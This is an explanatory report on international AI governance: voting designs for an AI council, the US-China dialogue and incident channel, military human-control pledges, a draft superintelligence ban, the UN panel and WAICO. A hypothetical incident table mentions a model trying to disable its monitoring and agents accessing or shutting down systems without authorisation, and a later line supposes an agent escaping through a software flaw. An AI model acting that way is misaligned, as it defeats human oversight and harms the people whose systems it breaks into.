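If each state had one vote, fourteen of the non-producers could pass the safety rule even if every state it would regulate objected. They might pass a bad one, since they would have little expertise and nothing to give up. A and B could also leave. In the earlier example of two pivotal states, each gained only 2 from an agreement, so either would leave if a rule reduced its payoff by more than that.

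Equal votes do not stop powerful states from applying pressure. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization were about to vote on a charge for greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The United States, which opposed the plan but had no veto, threatened its supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

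Weighting votes by compute has the opposite problem. A has 70% of the votes, so it can block any safety rule, even one that the other nineteen states support. A and B together have 80%, enough to weaken the rules even if the other eighteen states object. B might dislike this system nearly as much as the non-producers do, because it has no veto of its own.

Compute is also an odd basis for votes in a safety agreement. A state could gain votes by building the data centres the council was supposed to restrain, and would lose votes if it held back while others expanded. The council could freeze voting weights for several years, but states would then have a reason to build quickly before the next recalculation. The IMF does not have this problem because it wants its members to contribute money.

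The double majority protects both producers and non-producers. If A and B wanted to loosen a rule, they would need nine more states, including one or two more producers. The non-producers could not impose a rule on the producers without their consent. The IMF and the AIIB already require a certain share of the members as well as of the votes for their most important decisions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten controls by a vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries.

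If only A and B count as producers, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. This would probably happen if the United States and China defined "producer" to fit today's leading developers. Admitting C, D and E weakens both vetoes, but A and B might consider these states too minor to decide on their behalf. A and B would probably find it easiest to accept the stricter version, which requires four of the five producers, because they can block a rule that both oppose. The council could still overrule either of them alone, if that state would rather comply than leave.

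Requiring two kinds of approval can also delay decisions. The IMO's treaty on ballast water, adopted in 2004, needed ratification by thirty states that together had 35% of the world's merchant tonnage. It did not enter into force until 2017, largely because the tonnage requirement was hard to meet. The AI council could require both majorities to make or loosen permanent rules, and let a smaller group order a short emergency pause.

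### Recusal, rotating chairs and reviews

Recusal means that a state with a direct interest in a case does not vote on it. The Chicago Convention bars an ICAO council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. The UN Charter has a similar rule for Security Council decisions on settling disputes peacefully, but not for enforcement measures. Some lawyers argued that this rule should have stopped Russia from voting on Ukraine in February 2022. Russia voted anyway, and the Security Council has rarely enforced the rule against a permanent member.

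For AI, recusal would work best in individual cases, such as deciding whether a company broke a rule or whether its government reported an incident in time. The state where the company is based could present evidence and leave the decision to others. That state's main rival might also have to stand aside, since it would have its own reasons to find the company guilty. Recusal would work less well for general rules, because if every state with frontier developers had to abstain on testing requirements, the states that knew least about testing would write them.

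Rotating the chair gives more states a turn at running meetings and drafting compromises. Rotation did not end the long argument over the IAEA board, where working groups under Mexico and Brazil produced little in the 1980s. But in 1999 Slovenia, as chair of the board, found the one paragraph on which agreement seemed possible, and its wording led to that year's amendment. A small state may be better placed to do this because other states have less reason to suspect its motives.

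Rotation can also put a state in the chair when its own conduct is under discussion. The Security Council's presidency changes every month in alphabetical order. Russia held it in February 2022, and its ambassador presided over the meeting at which he vetoed the resolution on his country's invasion of Ukraine. Members can reduce this risk by choosing a chair who has no vote, as ICAO does with its council president, who serves for three years.

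The list of leading AI states will also change, so the council would have to decide again who counts as most advanced. The IAEA board does this every year, but it has never had an agreed formula. A working group in 1988 compared six ways of dividing the seats, including population, nuclear power development and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. By 1997 another group had won fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. An AI council would have similar trouble weighting its criteria, because the United States is far ahead of China in compute but much closer to it in test scores.

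In 1982 Spain proposed a more automatic way to allocate seats at the IAEA. The agency would designate the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, according to figures it had verified, and the number of seats would grow with the membership. In 1985 the Soviet Union called a later version of the plan radical and unjustified. By then every government could calculate what it would win or lose under the plan. A formula is probably easier to agree on before an organisation exists, when fewer states have seats to protect.

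A scheduled review may change nothing if the states under review can block the result. The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, but any change needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can keep its share by refusing. An AI council could instead let privileged seats expire after, say, six years unless both majorities renewed them, so the holders would have to persuade the others to keep the arrangement. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, but they might accept them if the limits on their own developers ended on the same date.

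## Leadership by the United States, alone or together with China

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. An American official said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed on a council, a voting rule or any limit on frontier training. Two proposals are more ambitious. In one, the United States and China would jointly lead a ban on building superintelligence. In the other, the United States would lead an alliance of friendly countries without China.

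### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to be planning to give up that control, so they gave up little by making the promise. But it covered one clearly defined decision, and both governments recorded it in their written accounts of the meeting.

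President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials had already met in New York to discuss early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. By the end of the visit, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

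On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported. Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions in a television interview the next day.

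In Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. These statements are compatible if he would accept rules agreed with China but not rules from an international body. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, or "super intelligence", is his term for AI). In the race models, this belief weakens restraint the most.

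Trump and Xi could meet again at the G20 summit, due in Miami in mid-December, which both have said they intend to attend.

### What each government wrote down

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet on the September summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the official Chinese account of what Xi said at the Shenzhen meeting.

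| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the Beijing summit, May | Nothing in the fact sheet | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Name of the talks, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
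| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent, in an interview) | AI should always remain under human control (Xi, with no mention of the military) |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House said he and China's leader had agreed to use his term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to use "AI" in writing.

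Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, while the White House uses it for AI in general. The difference matters little in a press release, but it could matter in a treaty. A government that wanted to hide an incident could use the researchers' definition to argue that the system involved was not superintelligent. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit all AI if the treaty used the White House's definition.

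The two governments disagree more seriously about what their talks are for. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). A Chinese spokesman called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China therefore wants more from the talks than the United States is willing to discuss.

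Wang also said after the September summit that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That promise isn't among his own ministry's eight points. If a commitment appears only in one side's spoken account, the other side can later deny it with few consequences.

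### Which incidents the channel would cover

Neither government's September text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but what counts as such a threat is also open to argument.

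VOA asked several specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

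These definitions would produce very different channels. Suppose the United States and China had to decide whether four incidents at an American developer should lead to a warning:

| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious harm | Unexpected behaviour in research, or a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on a research task copies harmless statistics from a Chinese health portal | Yes | No | Yes |
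| An agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers during a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model tries to disable its monitoring inside the developer's laboratory | No | No | Yes |
| An agent on a research task breaks into an Australian portal | No | Probably not | Yes |

The broadest definition would give the earliest warning but also produce the most reports, and each report might reveal to a rival what a developer's newest system can do. For example, if an agent escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, a full warning would disclose the flaw. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. One solution would be to report the affected systems and the immediate danger first and the technical cause later.

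A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach at least 29 days before it told Australia. Triolo argued that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to do the work. Neither government's text names an office to receive warnings at any hour, sets a deadline for sending them or specifies a consequence for failing to send them.

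A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Officials still had to judge which incidents qualified, but they could at least tell a possible nuclear detonation from an ordinary accident. They have no similarly obvious event to look for in AI.

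A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel run by technical staff might survive such a dispute better than one between ministers, because the staff could exchange routine messages when relations were good and wouldn't need a political decision to answer a call.

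### Humans in military decisions

A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes Bessent describing the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

A warship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would violate the first version, but probably not the others. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets would comply with the third version if a general had ordered the operation. Both countries' armed forces would find this version the easiest to accept, because a human could approve a campaign at the start and leave thousands of later decisions to machines.

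American plans appear to fit this narrower reading better. Frudd notes that seven weeks before Bessent's announcement, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks.

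Even a written promise would be hard to check, because the relevant software is inside classified systems. A human could also be involved in every decision without exercising much judgement or control, as might happen if an officer had ten seconds to approve each of fifty targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

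The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower and firmer than Shenzhen, which covers much more military activity but gives each government more room to say it has kept its word. With Shenzhen, the two states have led by setting an agenda through their example, but other states would have to guess what following it requires.

### A council that begins with two members

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would require far more of both countries. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and other states could join the agreement by accepting its restrictions and checks.

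| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips at an unmonitored site | Banned |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify | Banned |
| Using today's AI applications | Allowed |

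Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 66 times as much computation as the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, so the draft would end frontier training as companies now practise it. The limit on chips is also strict. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second each, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A small hidden group of chips could therefore still train a model, but only slowly.

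Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can keep up with the technology. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation, a limit of 10^24 would allow what had previously taken 2 × 10^24, and the council would have to halve the limit to keep the same restriction. If the council first had to persuade dozens of governments, a developer might use the new method before the limit changed.

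A council of the United States and China could act quickly only when both agreed, since each would have a veto. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, China could block a finding against itself. Excluding the accused state from the vote would leave its accuser as the only judge. In practice, the penalty for cheating would therefore be the other state's withdrawal, which would end the agreement.

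A third member could break ties, but the United States and China would probably never accept the same one. Britain is too close to the United States, and Russia is too close to China. Adding several members, so that no single state could decide between the two, might be more acceptable. The double majority in the earlier example of a twenty-member council would do this, though it would make decisions somewhat slower.

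States outside the council would gain access to monitored AI infrastructure by joining the agreement. Scher and colleagues also suggest pressuring those that refuse, including through economic sanctions and visa bans. A country such as India would then have to choose between obeying rules written by others and losing trade with the world's two largest economies. It could reasonably object to American and Chinese companies keeping models that Indian companies could no longer match.

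Scher and colleagues would answer that superintelligence might kill everyone, including Indians, so being second in AI is a small loss by comparison. The strength of this answer depends on how likely one thinks that outcome is. Someone who puts it at 10% could accept a very unequal treaty, while someone who puts it at one in a million would see the treaty mainly as a cartel. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and describe how states could build up to it in stages. The incident channel could be an early stage, but exchanging warnings does not commit states to the next stage.

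### An American alliance without China

The American government set out its own plan for leadership in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan proposes to export American chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The United States would also ask countries that supply the chip industry to match its export controls. If they refused, it could threaten tariffs or restrict foreign products made with American technology.

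If the United States supplied AI technology to its allies, it would gain customers and make those allies less likely to rely on Chinese systems. American standards would spread with American products. Allies would get technology they can't yet make but become more dependent on a government that could later withhold it. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands have some protection, since the United States cannot make advanced chips without their factories or equipment.

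Very little in the plan obliges the United States to slow down. It does propose that American officials test frontier models for national security risks, and allies could join or copy this testing. A year earlier, in *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, had suggested an alliance with stronger duties. Its members, including the United States, would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them.

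The allies might even benefit from paying the United States to accept limits. In the earlier example of two risky states, a state that restrains itself alone loses 2, while every other state gains 4. If eight allies each gave the United States 0.3, it would receive 2.4, for a net gain of 0.4, and each ally would be 3.7 better off. But China would also gain 4 and could keep developing. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, the allies would soon be paying for protection they no longer had.

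China could respond to an American alliance by creating a group of its own. Three days after the White House published its plan, China proposed the organisation that became WAICO, though the timing suggests that it had prepared the proposal beforehand. China could also withhold materials. In 2025, it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, minerals needed for many electronic products, and the United States was still seeking normal supplies in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Another possible response is to invest more in its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as they try to build a domestic supply, though he thinks they are many years behind.

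An alliance can agree on tests, standards and chip controls without China, perhaps faster than with it. It is much less suited to limiting the danger from frontier training, because the limits would not bind China and China would have more reason to see them as directed against it.

### Whether two states would be faster

Supporters of joint American and Chinese leadership have a strong argument, which is that only two countries need to agree. Epoch AI's October estimate put 82% of the world's AI compute in the two countries. Any rule that both enforced would cover most of the present danger, without the long wait for ratifications that delayed the shipping treaty on ballast water.

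A few powerful states have moved quickly before. In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took ten days to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They then opened it to all states, and more than a hundred signed. France and China refused. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980.

The three governments had argued about a test ban for years before those ten days, and they succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, which were harder to verify. A small group can conclude an agreement quickly once its members want the same thing, but keeping the group small does much less to get them to want it.

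The record on AI so far supports the same caution. American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2023 to talk about AI, held talks once, and agreed to start a dialogue again in 2026. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the race models are correct about how dangerous a narrow lead can be, that closeness also makes an agreement necessary.

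Two-state control may also be temporary, since Scher and colleagues think other developers would probably catch up in a couple of years without enforcement in other countries. Washington and Beijing could use that time to bring in the countries that make chips or host large data centres. If they spent it arguing over whose definition of an incident to use, the case for excluding other countries would weaken each month.

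### When two leaders fall out

China has repeatedly stopped useful talks because of other disputes. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, at the same meeting where he called for cooperation on AI safety.

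American politics poses a different kind of risk. A president can agree to a dialogue without the Senate, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of senators. If Trump made an agreement without this vote, a successor could leave it more easily than a treaty.

Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts in September as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. He may be right, but those contacts need named offices and regular work before a crisis, because an angry president can easily close a channel that nobody has used.

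### Safety in the same bargain as tariffs and chips

The United States and China have discussed AI largely through economic officials. Bessent, who leads the American side of the trade talks, also negotiated the incident channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during trade consultations just before the September summit. AI is seventh on China's list of eight results, after a $30 billion tariff reduction.

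Negotiating over two subjects together can make an agreement possible. If one country cares more about safety rules and the other cares more about lower tariffs, each can give way on the subject it cares less about. But linking the subjects can also end a safety agreement that would have survived alone. Suppose such an agreement is worth 2 to each country, and a new government in one of them decides it would gain 3 by ending a trade truce. If ending the truce also ends the safety agreement, the government still comes out ahead by 1, so it has reason to leave both. Had the deals been separate, it would have ended only the truce and kept the safety agreement.

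This problem may arise soon. Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November, so it will expire around 10 January 2027 unless they extend it again. If the truce collapsed then, there would have been little time to test the incident channel.

Chips would be even worse than tariffs to trade for a safety promise, because a government can restore a tariff in a day if the other side cheats but can't easily recover a chip it has sold. If Washington let China buy advanced chips in return for limits on training and China broke those limits, the chips would remain in Chinese data centres. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting give no sign that the two sides made such a trade, and Bessent said afterwards that Washington was still tightening its restrictions. A safer exchange would release computing capacity in stages, for uses inspectors could check.

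### What other states could still change

A good relationship between Washington and Beijing would not remove the objection that their leadership excludes other countries. It could make the problem worse, because two satisfied governments would have less reason to consult anyone else. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and that sources saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. The other members will therefore have little chance in Miami to discuss risks their citizens share.

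Other states can change a treaty that two powers draft. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Over the following months, states without nuclear weapons obtained changes, including a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. They did not get a deadline for disarmament, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992.

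The treaty was meant to stop those countries from building bombs, so the two superpowers needed their signatures. The United States and China need other states less for now, because they host nearly all frontier training. That will change if training becomes cheap enough to spread. Other governments would have more influence over a draft if they had already agreed among themselves what to ask for.

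## Organisations open to every state: the United Nations and the Shanghai body

Governments that want to influence rules made in Washington and Beijing need somewhere to work out a common position, and they have two new places to do it. At the UN, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI give all 193 members equal standing. In Shanghai, China is setting up WAICO and invites any willing government to join. No single country controls the UN's process, but WAICO's founder and host is China, one of the two pivotal states.

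### The UN's forty experts

The panel began as a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote, created the panel and the dialogue in a single resolution, and no member asked for a vote. According to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the panel is meant to advance scientific understanding and supply international talks with the best available evidence.

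The panel reviews existing research and does not run its own experiments. Its annual reports can inform policy but not prescribe it. Military AI is outside its mandate, so it has no role in interpreting what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions.

More than 2,600 candidates applied for the forty places. UN bodies reviewed the applications, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the people on it. Members serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two can share a nationality or an institution.

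The nationality limit allows the United States and China, which have about 82% of the world's AI compute, only four of the panel's forty members between them, or 10%. The IAEA, by contrast, reserves board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The UN's limit makes it harder for two countries to dominate the panel, but it also excludes most of the people who have trained a frontier model. The panel can consult those people, but a body that relies mainly on published research will usually learn of a dangerous capability after the developer does.

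In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. Another 72 member states did not vote.

The United States had been more successful with the Global Partnership on AI, where it obtained a clause that kept the partnership's experts away from governance. It could set conditions because the other founders wanted it to join. At the UN, the United States was already a member and had no veto in the General Assembly, so it could not stop the panel, which has two American members. But the vote does not oblige the American government to listen to the panel, or American companies to give it access to their models.

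The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and the UN scheduled the launch of its preliminary report for 1 July. The forty members therefore had less than five months from their appointment to write it, and governments would have only five days to read it before their meeting in Geneva. In that time the panel could summarise what researchers already knew, but it was unlikely to settle a question as difficult as how much computation makes a training run dangerous.

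The UN's report follows an earlier international scientific report on AI safety, which came out of the Bletchley summit. Its main advantage over that report is political, because a government in Africa or Latin America would find it harder to dismiss a panel it had helped to appoint than one that began at a British summit. This advantage depends on the panel's independence from governments, which appoint its members but do not approve their findings.

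### Two days in Geneva

The dialogue is the part of the UN's work that involves governments directly. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents it as a way to make AI governance reflect the priorities of all nations, including less technologically advanced ones. Companies, academics and civil society groups can also attend. The first meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

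The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, neither of which has a frontier developer to protect. The proposed themes included help for countries that lack computing power and skills, which governments had ranked first in the UN's consultation, as well as AI's social and economic effects and safe and trustworthy AI. Limits on frontier training could come up under the safety theme, but so could many easier subjects.

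Under the General Assembly's resolution, the formal outcome of the Geneva meeting is a summary written by the co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate it line by line, so no single state can block it, but no state has to accept it. The meeting therefore created no new obligations. After the New York meeting, the co-chairs are to look for common understandings among governments to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, so even that meeting is meant to prepare further talks.

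Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a data centre, demand a model for testing, stop a training run or penalise a government that hides an incident. The General Assembly, where every state has an equal vote, could not give them these powers over unwilling states, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

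The dialogue may still be useful to a country like Australia, which depended on OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach. Its government could use the meeting to find other governments with the same problem and draft a common request for faster warnings. It would then have to persuade the United States outside the meeting.

### What the Shanghai agreement creates

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

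WAICO's members provide a few other details. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions. Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* describes a draft that Kazakhstan's government published for comment before the signing.

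| Subject | What governments have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | Shanghai |
| Scope | Civilian AI only, according to the Kazakh draft |
| Aims | More international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI |
| Main functions | Aligning technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI |
| Keeper of the treaty and of members' formal approvals | The Chinese government |

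China's account of the signing omits WAICO's governing bodies, voting rules and funding. These details matter more than WAICO's aims, which hardly any government would oppose. They may still be public, because Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

The voting rule will largely determine how much control China has. If WAICO's 38 founding members each had one vote and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, any 26 other members could overrule China. If votes depended on financial contributions, China might have enough to block decisions alone, as it does in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. If decisions needed consensus, China would have a veto, but so would every other member. Members would also need to know who chooses the organisation's head, who would run it between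 votes.

Safety is among WAICO's aims, but none of its three main functions is specifically a safety task, such as testing frontier models or warning members of incidents. Common technical standards could help with safety if they included test methods, because a government without its own testing institute could then ask a developer for results comparable with those of other models. In 2025, Ma Zhaoxu of China's foreign ministry said WAICO would start with technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

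WAICO's support for open-source AI could work against safety. Open models benefit poor countries, which can run them on their own hardware without a foreign company's permission. But if a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall the copies. Promoting open models also helps Chinese companies, since some of their best models, such as Kimi K2.6, are open-weight. The effect on safety depends largely on whether WAICO also helps its members test models before adopting them.

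China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing WAICO on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get WAICO into operation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

The date the agreement took effect is less clear. Russia accepted it by government decree in November. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the decree, so the date may apply only to the decree. If the agreement did take effect then, it needed very few ratifications, since China had ratified it less than three weeks before.

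### Who joined and who stayed out

360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* names all 29 original signatories. The list fits the regional totals in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, which counts twelve Asian and ten African countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

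| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including the Middle East and the Caucasus | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
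| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | (none) |

These lists add up to 37 countries. Guo and Klerk.ru both give the number of founding members as 38, so one more country apparently signed on another date.

No G7 or EU country is among the 37. South Korea and Singapore, which both have strong AI research, are also missing, as are Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are investing heavily in data centres. Of the five countries that gave the BRICS group its name (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), only India is absent. India had hosted its own AI summit five months before the signing and also presents itself as a voice for developing countries, so it may have had little interest in joining an organisation led by China, its rival.

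WAICO's members do include some countries that matter to the supply of compute. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out. Their membership would be useful if WAICO ever began monitoring data centres.

But WAICO could not limit most frontier training by itself. Even if every country except the United States joined, its members would have only about 28% of the world's AI compute.

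### What a host gains

A host government decides who can attend in person. A treaty obliges the United States, which hosts the UN's headquarters in New York, to admit people on UN business. It still refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it denied one to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video instead. China could similarly keep out a Taiwanese chip engineer whom WAICO wanted to consult.

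China's role as the treaty's keeper, or depositary, could raise the same problem. A depositary is supposed to act impartially, and most of its work is clerical. But a government of disputed status that wants to join must first get the depositary to accept its papers. WAICO has only one depositary, whereas the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests had three (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), so that a government which one of them didn't recognise could go to another.

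The host also has an advantage in staffing. A new organisation needs people to draft its budget and rules of procedure before it has a recruitment process, and the host's officials are the easiest to find. Members can change these early drafts, but they may not bother unless something goes badly wrong. Reserving senior posts for several regions or appointing a head from another country would reduce this advantage.

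Hosting also helps China shape the agenda. The signing took place on the eve of Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) presents the signing as a major outcome of the conference. Foreign ministers who come for WAICO can also meet Chinese companies, and the Chinese government can choose which subjects the programme features prominently.

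Commercial deals can make membership more attractive. On the day Kazakhstan joined WAICO, Kazakh and Chinese organisations signed more than 70 deals worth over $15 billion, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). This does not prove that China bought Kazakhstan's membership, since the two countries are neighbours that trade heavily and officials often save deals for a presidential visit. But a government that expected billions in investment that week would have had a good reason not to embarrass its host by declining to join.

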